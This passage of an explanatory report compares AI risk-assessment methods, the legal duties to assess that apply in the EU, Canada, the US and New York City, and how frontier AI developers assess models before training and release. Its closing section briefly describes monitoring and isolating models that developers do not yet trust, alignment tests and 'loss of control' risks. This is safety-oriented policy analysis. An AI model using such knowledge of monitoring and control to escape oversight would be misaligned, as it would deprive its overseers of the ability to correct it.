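Even so, a questionnaire has advantages for a city with few specialists. It is quicker than a full study, all project teams answer the same questions, and anyone can see and criticise the weights. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* site also offers its tool free, under an open-source licence, to users outside the federal government. The city could use the tool to decide which projects deserve a closer look, as long as it marked unknown answers as unknown and did not treat a low score as permission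 to go ahead.

### Ranking hazards by likelihood and severity

Once the city has a list of hazards, it needs to decide which to deal with first. The most common tool for this is a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other. Assessors place each hazard in a cell, and the cell's colour shows the hazard's priority. A wrongful loss of benefits might be unlikely but severe, while a confusing letter might be likely but minor. A team can fill in the grid in an afternoon, before anyone has built a model.

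Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed mathematically that a risk matrix can give the same rating to risks of very different sizes and can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. Typical matrices could correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%.

An invented example shows how the order goes wrong. Take a matrix with two bands for likelihood, divided at 50%, and two for loss, divided at 50 units. A hazard that is high on one side and low on the other counts as medium, and one that is low on both counts as low:

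| Hazard | Likelihood | Loss | Matrix rating | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confusing letters | 65% | 10 | Medium | 6.5 |
| Payments stopped in error | 40% | 35 | Low | 14 |

The matrix ranks the letters above the stopped payments, although the stopped payments have more than twice the expected loss. Such errors are most common when frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe, which is a normal pattern. Cox showed that in such cases a matrix can do worse than setting priorities at random. Different assessors may also put the same hazard in different cells, because words such as "likely" and "serious" leave room for judgement.

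Risk matrices have a reasonable defence, because Cox compared them with a ranking based on known probabilities and losses, which a city doesn't have at the outset. A matrix at least makes people state what they believe, when in practice they might otherwise just argue in a meeting and record nothing. Cox also set out design rules under which every risk in the top category is larger than every risk in the bottom one, though a matrix that follows them may still sort the middle badly. Duijm (2015), in *Recommendations on the Use and Design of Risk Matrices*, suggested plotting hazards on continuous scales instead, so that assessors can draw their uncertainty as a range.

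These replies support using a matrix to start a discussion, but not to allocate a budget or declare a hazard acceptable. For the benefits tool, the city could write a range beside each hazard, such as 1 to 10 wrongful stoppages per 1,000 claims, and note what evidence would narrow it.

### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis, which engineers developed for military equipment in the 1940s, examines failures in more detail. A team lists the parts of a system or the steps in a process, then asks how each one could fail, what the effects would be, what might cause the failure and how the team could detect it. The benefits tool's steps include collecting records, scoring claims, sending high-scoring claims to investigators and deciding what to do about a claim. In the first step, a record of a change of address could be missing, which would make an honest family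 look as if it had hidden something.

Many versions of the method score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for how often it occurs, and for how hard it is to detect. The team then multiplies the three numbers to get a risk priority number. Suppose the city is comparing these two failures:

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A family loses all its benefits after a false accusation | 9 | 2 | 5 | 90 |
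| A needless check delays a payment | 5 | 6 | 4 | 120 |

The product ranks the delayed payment first, although the lost benefits are a much graver harm. That order might be right if delays are common enough, but the product can't show whether it is, because the scores are only ranks. An occurrence score of 6 means more frequent than a 2, but not necessarily three times as frequent. Multiplying the scores treats the distances between ranks as measured quantities.

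Putting invented quantities behind the ranks shows how much this matters. Let the false accusation cost a family €10,000, happen in 1 claim in 1,000, and escape detection half the time. Let the delay cost €500, happen in 1 claim in 100, and escape detection 40% of the time:

false accusation = €10,000 × 0.001 × 0.5 = €5 per claim

delayed payment = €500 × 0.01 × 0.4 = €2 per claim

The order reverses. If the accusation happened in only 1 claim in 10,000, its expected cost would be €0.50 and the delay would come first again. Both sets of figures fit the same ranks.

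The product also distorts the choice of remedy. Lowering the first failure's occurrence from 2 to 1 halves its product, from 90 to 45. Lowering the second's from 6 to 5 only reduces its product from 120 to 100, even if this spares many more people. For reasons like these, the American and German car industry bodies AIAG and VDA replaced the product in their joint handbook in 2019 with priority tables that give severity the most weight.

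The city can stop multiplying the scores and keep the list of failures, which is more valuable. It could require a safeguard for any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, however rare it seems. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) includes failure mode analysis in a proposed internal audit that runs alongside AI development. A team can begin the analysis with only a planned process, but it will have to guess the occurrence and detection scores until it has something to test.

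### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

A list of component failures can miss harms that occur when every component works. The benefits model might rank claims as intended, and the investigators might follow their instructions, yet honest families could still lose their rent money because nobody designed a quick way to correct a mistake. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding such problems. In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) treat safety as a matter of control: who can act, on what information, and with what limits.

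The analysis starts with losses, the outcomes that the people involved want to avoid. For the city, these could include a household losing income it is entitled to, unlawful discrimination, and public money going to fraud. The team then names hazards, which in STPA are system states that could lead to a loss, for example that payments to an eligible household have stopped.

Next, the team draws the control structure. The city council sets the policy, managers choose the score threshold, the model ranks claims, investigators examine them, and caseworkers start or stop payments. Information should also flow back up, so that when claimants appeal, the results reach the managers, who adjust the threshold. An arrow missing from the diagram often reveals a problem, such as successful appeals never reaching the people who maintain the model, which can let the same mistake continue for years.

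The team then takes each action that someone in the diagram can perform and asks how it could cause a hazard. STPA has four standard prompts for this. The table applies them to suspending a payment.

| Prompt | Unsafe action in the benefits office |
|---|---|
| Someone fails to act when needed | Staff keep paying a fraudulent claim because it had a low rank |
| Someone acts when they should not | Staff suspend an honest family's payments because of a high score |
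| Someone acts too early, too late or in the wrong order | Staff suspend payments before the family has had time to answer a letter |
| The action lasts too long or ends too soon | The suspension continues after the family has sent the missing papers |

In the last step, the team works out why each unsafe action might happen. A caseworker may suspend payments on a high score because the screen shows the score without the reasons for it, or because managers reward speed. The team can then draw a requirement from each cause, such as a rule that nobody may suspend a payment on a score alone. The city can write such rules into a contract before it has data or a model, which makes STPA attractive at the start of a project.

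Researchers have tried the method on AI in several studies. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *From Plane Crashes to Algorithmic Harm*, interviewed 30 industry practitioners about how they handled social and ethical risks, and asked for their reactions to STPA and failure mode analysis. Their answers suggested that both methods could give this work a useful structure but would be hard to fit into fast-moving product teams. In *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), Rismani and colleagues applied both methods to software that generates images from text. They found social and ethical hazards in how models, users and development teams interacted, even though they had little information about the model.

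Later studies applied STPA to more kinds of systems. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) used it on three cases, which involved linear regression, reinforcement learning and generative models, and concluded that the main steps applied with a few adaptations. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applied it to a published safety argument about controlling an AI agent and identified causes of failure that a less structured analysis might miss.

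These results are encouraging for the second of the four outcomes, finding risks, but they come mostly from exercises by researchers who already knew the method well. An ordinary city team might find fewer risks and would probably need a trained facilitator. None of the case studies followed a system into use to see whether its developers changed the design or whether fewer people came to harm.

STPA can produce a long list of unsafe actions without showing which are most likely. Its results also depend on the losses the team chooses at the start. If a city lists only fraud and legal costs, even a careful analysis will cover dangers to the city and leave out harm to residents.

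### Rights and participation

The methods described so far deal mainly with how a tool might go wrong. The Dutch method IAMA (human rights and algorithms impact assessment) also covers whether the tool's purpose justifies using it. Researchers at Utrecht University, including Janneke Gerards and Mirko Tobias Schäfer, wrote it for the Dutch interior ministry in 2021. A team from different professions discusses a series of questions and records its answers. IAMA's first three parts cover why the organisation wants an algorithm, what data and model it would use, and how staff would use the output.

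The fourth part covers fundamental rights. The team identifies which rights the algorithm would affect and how seriously. It then asks whether the algorithm would achieve its aim, whether a less intrusive measure would also achieve it, and whether the aim justifies the remaining interference with those rights. For the benefits tool, the affected rights would include privacy, equal treatment and social security.

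Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the model finds 15 more frauds per 1,000 checks than random selection would. The team would have to decide whether that gain justifies scoring every claimant and searching their records. It would also have to ask whether clearer forms could prevent some wrongful payments without any investigation. A risk matrix doesn't address the second question, because it assesses a tool the city already intends to build.

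This makes IAMA well suited to the start of a project, but the answers are hard to check. Two sensible teams could weigh the same interference differently, and officials who want the tool may find their own aim convincing. The written record helps only if an independent person reads it and can respond.

HUDERIA is a methodology for assessing an AI system's risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe's Committee on Artificial Intelligence adopted it as non-binding guidance in November 2024. The Council is an intergovernmental human rights organisation separate from the EU. The project team first analyses the context, looking for risk factors in the system's application, design and deployment. This helps the team decide how much further work the project needs. The team then engages with the people affected, assesses the risks and impacts, and writes a mitigation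 plan. It reviews the results as the system or its surroundings change.

HUDERIA breaks severity into the gravity of a harm, the number of people it affects and how reversible it is. These distinctions would help the city compare harms such as a delayed payment, which might affect thousands of people but be easy to put right, and an eviction, which might affect a few families but be almost impossible to undo. A single score of 7 for both would hide that difference. The user still has to decide how to combine these elements, and doing the full process well takes time and legal knowledge.

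Both methods call for discussion with affected people, but officials can still control the agenda. Data & Society, a research institute in New York, has worked on ways to share that control. Its report *Assembling Accountability* (Moss, Watkins and colleagues, 2021) argued that the "impacts" in an assessment are only stand-ins for the harms people experience, and that the assessment can miss those harms if the developer alone chooses what to measure. In 2023 the institute set up an Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab to pilot assessments with the communities that AI systems affect.

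In a community assessment of the benefits tool, claimants would help choose the losses before the experts filled in a matrix or drew a control structure. They might put the fear of an unannounced visit or the work of proving their innocence near the top, and an error rate measures neither. They could do this from a plain description of the plan, without a working model. The city would have to pay people for their time, include claimants who don't belong to organised groups, and find participants who would feel safe criticising the office that pays their benefits. It would also have to say beforehand what the group could change. Amsterdam's Participation Council, for instance, could only give advice.

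A small city could combine parts of these methods. It could start with the purpose questions from IAMA and a claimant workshop, because either might end the project. If the project continued, the city could use a short STPA to turn the concerns into requirements for the supplier, then add failure mode analysis once there was a process to examine in detail. The scored questionnaire would help it compare the tool with its other projects, and the ISO or NIST documents would help it assign the work and repeat it.

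| Method | What the team puts in | What it gets out | Skill needed | Usable before a system exists? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Purpose, planned data and uses, people affected | Record of benefits, harms and measures | Knowledge of the system and its setting | Yes, with gaps about data and model |
| ISO/IEC 42001 with 23894 | Policy, risk criteria, list of systems | Management system, risk records, treatment plan | Management and audit experience | Yes, for the organisation; partly for a single tool |
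| NIST framework | Context, risk tolerance, later test results | Go/no-go decision, then tests and plans | Mixed team; testing skills for Measure | Map yes, most of Measure no |
| Canada's questionnaire | Answers to 106 questions | Score and level from I to IV | Modest, but across several fields | Yes, though unknown answers lower the score |
| Risk matrix | List of hazards, estimates of likelihood and severity | Rough priorities | Little to fill in, more to design well | Yes, from guesses |
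| Failure mode and effects analysis | Steps or components and how each could fail | List of failures, causes and safeguards | Detailed knowledge of the process | Partly, from a planned design |
| STPA | Losses, and a diagram of who controls what | Unsafe actions, their causes and design requirements | Training or a facilitator | Yes, from a planned control structure |
| IAMA | Aim, planned algorithm, rights affected | Reasoned judgement on whether the aim justifies the interference | Legal, technical and policy knowledge | Yes |
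| HUDERIA | Context, affected people's views, severity and likelihood | Risk and impact assessment with a mitigation plan | Human rights expertise and skill in consultation | Yes, then repeated |
| Community assessment | Plain description of the plan, participants' experience | Harms and priorities as affected people see them | Facilitation and trust | Yes |

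## Who is required to assess, at what moment, and do they comply?

A city can usually choose its assessment method, but a law may determine whether and by when it must assess. Most such laws set the deadline at deployment, long after the city has settled the tool's purpose, data and model. Evidence on compliance is scarce, and much of it comes from people who searched for published reports and found few.

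### The provider's duty in the EU

The EU's AI Act divides risk assessment between the provider and the deployer. Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to maintain a risk management process throughout the system's life. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and estimate them for intended use and foreseeable misuse. It must update this assessment with what it learns from monitoring after release, and reduce the risks until what remains is acceptable. It must also test the system before release against thresholds it set in advance.

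The EU AI Act's risk management duty formally starts early, because the process covers design and development. But the Act exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into use, apart from tests in real-world conditions. A provider that abandons a project in development therefore never has to show anyone a risk file. A provider that reaches the market has to show afterwards that it managed the risks during development, and it is easier to reconstruct that record later than to manage the risks at the time.

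For most listed uses, including benefits, the provider also carries out the conformity assessment that a system must pass before sale, with no outside body involved. Regulators can ask for the documents, but the public can't.

### The deployer's duty in the EU

Article 27 of the AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. An employer outside these groups that buys CV-sorting software has no such duty, although the European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists that software as high-risk. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt.

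The deployer has to describe:

1. how it will use the system in its own work;
2. for how long and how often;
3. which groups of people the system is likely to affect;
4. the specific risks of harm to those groups;
5. how people will oversee the system;
6. what it will do if a risk materialises, including how it will handle complaints.

The fourth and fifth items depend on documents from the provider, because the deployer must take account of the provider's information about risks and describe oversight "according to the instructions for use". A city at the idea stage has neither document, so it could describe its process and name the affected groups in the first week but could complete the rest only once there was a product. The list also leaves out the main questions in the Dutch IAMA method, such as whether a less intrusive measure would achieve the same aim.

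The duty applies to the first use of a system. In similar cases, a deployer may rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the provider, so ten cities that buy the same tool might file nearly the same text. The deployer must update the information if it considers that something has changed, but it also has the least reason to reopen the assessment.

The benefits tool would probably fall under Article 27, because the Act's list of sensitive uses includes AI that public authorities use to evaluate whether people qualify for benefits, or to reduce or reclaim them. The Act exempts some systems that do minor or preparatory work, but not systems that profile people. Scoring claimants for fraud is profiling, so the city could not claim the exemption by arguing that its model only picks claims for a person to check. FRA (2025), the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, warned that the exemption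 could become a loophole unless authorities apply it clearly and narrowly. It also asked for clear guidance on the assessments.

The deployer sends the completed assessment to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for AI systems, but doesn't have to wait for a reply. Public authorities must also enter a summary of the findings in an EU database, with exceptions for areas such as policing and migration. Banks and insurers don't have to publish anything. Equality bodies and similar authorities can request documents from the regulator when they need them for their work.

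Article 27 does not require a deployer to abandon a project if the assessment's result is bad. A regulator could act against a dangerous system, but only through a separate procedure under its general powers. The penalty for skipping the assessment is unclear. The Act sets fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover for breaches of certain articles, but Article 27 is not among them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, added some supply-chain duties to that list but not the duty to assess under Article 27. For most deployers, the penalty will therefore depend on national law.

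### Postponement to December 2027

Neither duty applies yet. The 2026 amendments moved the start date for listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. Lawmakers said they made the change because standards and national preparations were late. By October 2026 the European standards bodies had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline.

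Systems already in use on the start date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A city that starts using its benefits tool in November 2027 could run it for almost three years before having to comply. A bank that introduces a credit-scoring system in the same month might never have to assess it if the design stays much the same. This gives organisations a reason to launch before the start date and then avoid significant design changes, even those that would make the system fairer.

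Some industry groups wanted lawmakers to drop Article 27. ECNL, a civil society group, welcomed the decision to keep it. Its *AI Omnibus* reports that a data protection assessment might effectively have replaced the Article 27 assessment. Under the final text, deployers can copy or refer to relevant parts of their data protection assessment, but must still assess the effects on fundamental rights before deployment.

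The amendments also removed an obstacle to finding bias. To check whether a model treats ethnic groups differently, a city may need to know claimants' ethnicity, which data protection law treats as especially sensitive. Deployers of high-risk systems may now use such data for this purpose if this is strictly necessary and other data, such as synthetic records, would not be enough. They must restrict access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias. The European Union did not require deployers to run these checks, so a city can still choose not to.

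### The Commission's draft template and its cost figures

The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, published on 16 November 2026, announced a draft questionnaire for Article 27. The AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, wrote the questionnaire with help from FRA, and its questions follow the Article's list of what an assessment must contain. A draft notice published with the questionnaire explains who must assess, when, and how the deployer's duty relates to the provider's.

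The Commission is taking comments until 15 January 2027. It also asked deployers to volunteer by 4 December 2026 to try the template on one of their own systems. Deployers will have to use the final version, which the Commission plans to turn into an online tool. A common form should make assessments easier to compare. However, organisations that volunteer are likely to be better prepared than most, so the trial may make the template look easier to complete than it is.

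The Commission's best-known cost estimates cover providers rather than the deployers who will fill in this template. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) repeats an earlier estimate that complying with the rules for high-risk systems would cost a company at most about €10,000 if it already follows standard business procedures. Some companies would pay another €3,000 to €7,500 for verification, for a total of up to about €17,500. According to the same document, there were no reliable calculations of what compliance costs businesses, because most of the Act did not yet apply.

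The European Commission also surveyed companies that had pledged to follow parts of the Act early, and received 44 responses. A fifth of those that answered the cost question expected to pay at least 80% more without harmonised standards. The Commission settled on an average increase of 34%, which would raise the €17,500 to about €23,500. These are forecasts by a small group of volunteers, almost half of them large companies.

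For a deployer, the main costs would be staff time, legal advice and any consultation. A city could keep them very low by copying its supplier's answers, or spend far more than €10,000 on workshops with claimants. An average cost per system would not show this difference.

### The older data protection duty

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation already requires the city to carry out an impact assessment before any high-risk processing of personal data. Training a model on claimants' records is itself processing, so this duty can apply before the model exists. By then the city would have chosen its purpose and probably its records, but it would not yet have a product to defend.

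If this assessment shows a high risk that the city cannot reduce, the city must consult the data protection authority, which can stop the project by forbidding the processing. But the city judges for itself whether the remaining risk is high enough to report, and outsiders can rarely check that judgement because these assessments usually stay private.

### What the Dutch auditors counted

Before the AI Act's duties applied, the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 government organisations about the AI they were using or trying out (*Focus on AI in Central Government*, 2024). They reported 433 systems. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of these, and only about 5% of the 433 appeared in the public Algorithm Register.

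The organisations reported their own systems, so the count leaves out any that they forgot or did not regard as AI. A completed assessment might have been a thorough study or a short form. The figure shows only whether organisations did an assessment, not what they found or changed.

The count of Dutch government AI systems without a risk assessment is better evidence that organisations often don't assess when nobody makes them than that they broke the law. In 2024 no general law required Dutch agencies to assess every AI system, and many of the systems were experiments or helped with internal office work. Data protection law may have required an assessment for some of the unassessed systems, but it might not for a tool that sorts internal documents. Amsterdam, which did several assessments of Smart Check, was unusually careful.

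### Canada's directive and its published record

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds most federal departments, but not cities or private companies. It covers systems that make administrative decisions about people, or help officials make them, on matters such as visas or benefits. National security systems are exempt. Departments must publish the final assessment results on the government's open data portal before a system goes into production.

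The level a project receives in the assessment also determines whether it needs senior approval. A Level III system needs approval from the department's most senior official, and a Level IV system needs approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. Projects at the two lower levels need no such approval. The people who fill in the questionnaire therefore influence whether anyone senior has to approve the project.

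Departments have published only a few dozen assessments since the directive took full effect in 2020, while the public register of federal AI systems that the government opened in November 2025 lists more than 400 systems. Much of this gap does not reflect non-compliance, because many of the registered systems translate text, transcribe meetings or search documents and do not help officials decide anyone's case. Others were still in development.

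At least one department, National Defence, used AI tools in a recruitment campaign without completing the assessment, *The Globe and Mail* reported in 2021. The newspaper found this out by asking, because the portal doesn't list systems that were never assessed. Outsiders can now compare the portal with the newer register, which should make such cases easier to spot.

Publishing the results of assessments is useful even when few people read them. EPIC, a US privacy group, argues in *Risk Assessments* that the exercise can turn into box-ticking unless the assessments, or at least summaries, are published. EPIC also accepts that publication alone is not enough. Canada's summaries, for instance, show a department's answers but not the evidence behind them.

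### US federal agencies

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the rules for AI in US federal agencies. Its memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, replaced a Biden administration version. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on people's rights or safety. One example would be a model that largely determined whether someone lost a federal benefit. The memorandum does not cover city or private systems.

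Before an agency deploys high-impact AI, it must test the system and complete an impact assessment. The assessment covers the system's purpose and expected benefit, data quality, effects on privacy and civil rights, and costs. Someone in the agency who did not develop the system must review it, and an official must accept the risk in writing. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they followed these practices, and they must stop using high-impact systems that don't comply.

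That is a stronger sanction than Article 27 contains, but agencies can avoid it. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement if following it would increase risks overall or seriously obstruct critical work. The agency must report the waiver to OMB and publish a summary. Limited pilots can also be exempt. These rules don't require an agency to assess a system it decides is not high-impact.

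Agencies publish yearly inventories of their AI uses, but not the full assessments. In January 2026 *WIRED* reported that the Department of Homeland Security's inventory listed Mobile Fortify, a facial recognition app for immigration officers, as both high-impact and deployed. Yet Immigration and Customs Enforcement, one of the agencies using the app, indicated that it had not yet identified the app's potential effects through an impact assessment. OMB had issued the memorandum before officers received the app.

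This case shows that an agency can deploy a system before assessing it, even when a rule requires the assessment first, but one app cannot show how often agencies comply. The case came to light because the agency reported it. An agency that gave vaguer answers, or classified the app as low-impact, would have attracted less attention.

### California and Colorado

EPIC reports that California's privacy agency finished writing its rules on risk assessments in July 2025. Businesses covered by the rules must assess certain risky uses of personal data before starting them. These uses include training a system to make significant decisions about people, so a company may have to assess a hiring model before training it. Businesses have until the end of 2027 to assess uses that were already under way at the start of 2026.

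A business sends the agency summary information and a signed statement, and provides the full report only on request. The first submissions are due in April 2028, so it is too early for compliance figures. The agency will then know which businesses filed, but it will have to identify those that should have filed and did not.

Colorado passed a broader law in 2024. It would have required companies using high-risk AI for important decisions, such as those on jobs, loans and housing, to complete an impact assessment, repeat it every year, and do another after a substantial change. It influenced bills in many other states, but no company ever had to carry out an assessment under it. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with Senate Bill 26-189, which starts on 1 January 2027. The new law drops the compulsory impact assessment and relies on notices,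 explanations and human review.

### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers automated tools that screen candidates for jobs or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and of each racial or ethnic group:

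impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.40, or 0.75. The law requires an audit before an employer can use the tool, but it sets no pass mark. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although it might well be breaking anti-discrimination laws.

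In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) tested whether a job seeker could find the documents that the law requires. They had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports for 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates for 13 (3.3%).

The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. The city's rules cover a tool only if its output is the sole factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or can override human judgement. An employer whose recruiters look at a score alongside a CV may decide that the law does not apply, and it doesn't have to tell anyone. Other employers may not use such tools at all. Some may have had an audit, disliked the result and dropped the tool, which would be a success for the law but would look like evasion to outsiders. The students may also have missed a few reports, since employers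 can put them where applicants rarely look.

The true compliance rate depends on how many of the 391 employers used a tool that the law covers, which nobody outside the companies knows. The shares in this table are invented to show how much that matters. They assume that all 18 published reports came from employers who had to publish one:

| Share of employers using a covered tool | Employers with a duty | Share of them with a published report |
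|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 20 | 92% |
| 10% | about 39 | 46% |
| 25% | about 98 | 18% |
| 50% | about 196 | 9% |
| 100% | 391 | 4.6% |

The same 18 reports are consistent with near-perfect compliance or almost none. Wright and colleagues used the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an observer can't tell whether a missing report is lawful. The city could fix this fairly simply by requiring employers to publish a short statement, with a reason, when they decide that a tool is not covered. Employers would object to the extra paperwork, but the statement would let an inspector check the decision.

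New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces Local Law 144, reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025) reports that the New York State Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance. The city had not proved these breaches, and some companies may have accounted for more than one.

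Even so, the gap between 1 and 17 is too large to be explained by chance differences in judgement. It suggests that official counts depend heavily on how hard the inspectors look. The department also relied on complaints and had received only two. A rejected applicant may not know that software scored her, and three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline about these tools did not reach the right place. The low number of complaints is therefore a poor measure of how many employers comply.

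Together, the two studies indicate that widespread non-compliance is likely. Neither gives a citywide rate or shows whether the published audits led to changes in any employer's tool.

### Why most duties begin at deployment

The table compares the latest moment at which each duty applies. Many organisations could start earlier, and some guidance encourages them to.

| Duty | Who must assess | Latest lawful moment | Is the result public? | Can it stop a project? | Known compliance |
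|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 9 | Providers of high-risk systems | Before release, then continuously | No | Yes, if the residual risk is unacceptable | Not yet in force |
| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Public bodies and some private deployers | Before first use | Summary, for most public bodies | Not by itself | Not yet in force |
| EU data protection assessment | Organisations planning high-risk processing | Before the processing starts | Usually not | Yes, the authority can forbid it | Hard to check from outside |
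| Canada's directive | Most federal departments | Before production | Yes | Yes, at Levels III and IV | A few dozen published; total required unknown |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Federal agencies with high-impact AI | Before deployment | Partly, through inventories | Yes, unless the agency grants a waiver | At least one late assessment; no overall rate |
| California's privacy rules | Businesses making certain uses of personal data | Before the use starts, including some training | No | No automatic stop | First submissions due in 2028 |
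| Colorado's 2024 law | Companies using high-risk AI | Replaced before it took effect | Not in full | No automatic stop | None |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Employers using covered hiring tools | Within the year before use | Yes, a summary | Only if there is no audit | 18 reports among 391 employers |

Lawmakers have practical reasons to require assessment at deployment. A regulator can identify the day a system goes into use, whereas a project may begin with a conversation that nobody records. Regulators also have less to inspect before deployment, and a duty to assess every idea would cover many systems that are never built. Lawmakers who want to encourage research are reluctant to regulate it before there is a product, as the exemption in the AI Act shows.

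The drawback is that the duty applies when a project is hardest to stop. Negative answers on the Article 27 template are therefore more likely to lead to an extra safeguard than to cancellation, though no one has yet been able to test this.

Some duties begin earlier because they are tied to something a project needs at the start. The EU's data protection rules and California's new ones apply when an organisation begins to use personal data, which can happen before training. Funding could also trigger an assessment. In May 2026 the Commission's research department published *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) as advice for researchers who apply for EU money or already receive it. It explains how to combine a fundamental rights assessment with a project's ethics assessment. The advice is not binding, but it reaches applicants while the funder can still refuse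 the grant. Developers of general-purpose models, which have no single use to assess, come under separate rules.

A city can start its assessment earlier than the law requires. It could write the first three items of Article 27 before it invites bids, and require bidders to supply the information about risks and oversight that it needs for the rest. If no bidder can explain how the tool treats single parents, for example, the city will learn this before it signs the contract. It would still have to update the assessment before launch, when it has a system to test.

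## What do frontier AI developers assess before training a model?

Before training a model, frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models) mainly decide how they will respond if later tests reveal a danger. Their models have no single use to assess, so they concentrate on what a model can do, which they mostly learn by testing a model that already exists.

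### Why the start of training matters

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that GPT-4, released in 2023, cost more than $100 million to train. A company that has spent that much on a model has a strong reason to release it.

The company also can't fully predict what the model will be able to do. OpenAI used much smaller training runs to forecast how well GPT-4 would predict text, but such forecasts don't show how good a model will be at a specific task, such as finding security flaws. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) warn in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that capabilities may improve quickly and unpredictably, perhaps before adequate safeguards exist. Some harms from AI could be too large or too permanent for developers to rely on learning from accidents, which is partly how aviation became safer.

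Harm can also occur before release. OpenAI lets staff use new models for ordinary work before releasing them, and at that stage a model can reach the internet and the company's internal messages and source code. Even during training, a model may take a huge number of actions that no person checks one by one. An assessment just before release comes too late to prevent harm at either stage.

### How a frontier safety framework works

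A frontier safety framework is a company's policy for identifying and limiting catastrophic risks from its models. Twelve companies published one after a summit in Seoul in 2024. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* had already recommended the basic approach, advising companies to set risk thresholds in advance, commit to safeguards for each, and be ready to pause if the safeguards were not in place.

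OpenAI's rules on cyberattacks show the usual steps:

1. **Name the risks.** OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers cyberattacks, weapons such as biological and chemical ones, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over a model. It is concerned with severe harm, such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.
2. **Set capability thresholds.** In the lowest tier for cyberattacks, a model may offer no more help than public sources do. In the highest, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.
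3. **Test the model.** Automated tests come first. A low score can help rule out a dangerous capability, but a high score doesn't prove that the model has it, so the company also considers evidence from experts and outside testers.
4. **Match the safeguards to the result.** If the remaining risk is too high, the company does not deploy the model until it has added enough protection.
5. **Decide.** An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leaders accept or reject it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

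The tests can understate what a model can do, because users may later find better prompts or connect it to better tools. OpenAI therefore treats the results of a single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities. It has sometimes assumed that a model had crossed a threshold because it could not rule out that possibility.

A company could apply the same caution before training. Suppose a score of 70% on a hacking test signals danger, and the current model scores 50%. If forecasts for the next model range from 55% to 80%, the company can't rule out a dangerous result, so it should have the safeguards ready before the run begins. If the forecasts range from 52% to 60%, it could start the run and test the model partway through. This approach depends on the forecast, and developers have no standard way to forecast dangerous skills.

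### Before training, before staff use, before release

OpenAI's rules are spread over several documents. One of them, the *Preparedness Framework*, requires sufficient safeguards before deployment for a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold. A model that reaches "Critical" needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. The Critical requirement can interrupt a training run, but it applies to a model already under development.

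OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) reports that a model must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolating and monitoring the model, because it does not yet trust the model to behave as its developers intend. Before staff use the model outside that isolation, the company tests this alignment and how easily monitors can follow the model's behaviour. One test replays records of staff coding sessions to see how the model would act. OpenAI's process requires more tests before release, including external tests for the most capable models.

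Training belongs to the first of these stages, so a review between stages comes too late to decide whether a run should start. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) comes closer to a check before training, arguing that safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and feedback, usually after it has learned from a large body of text, so even this check would come partway through the project.

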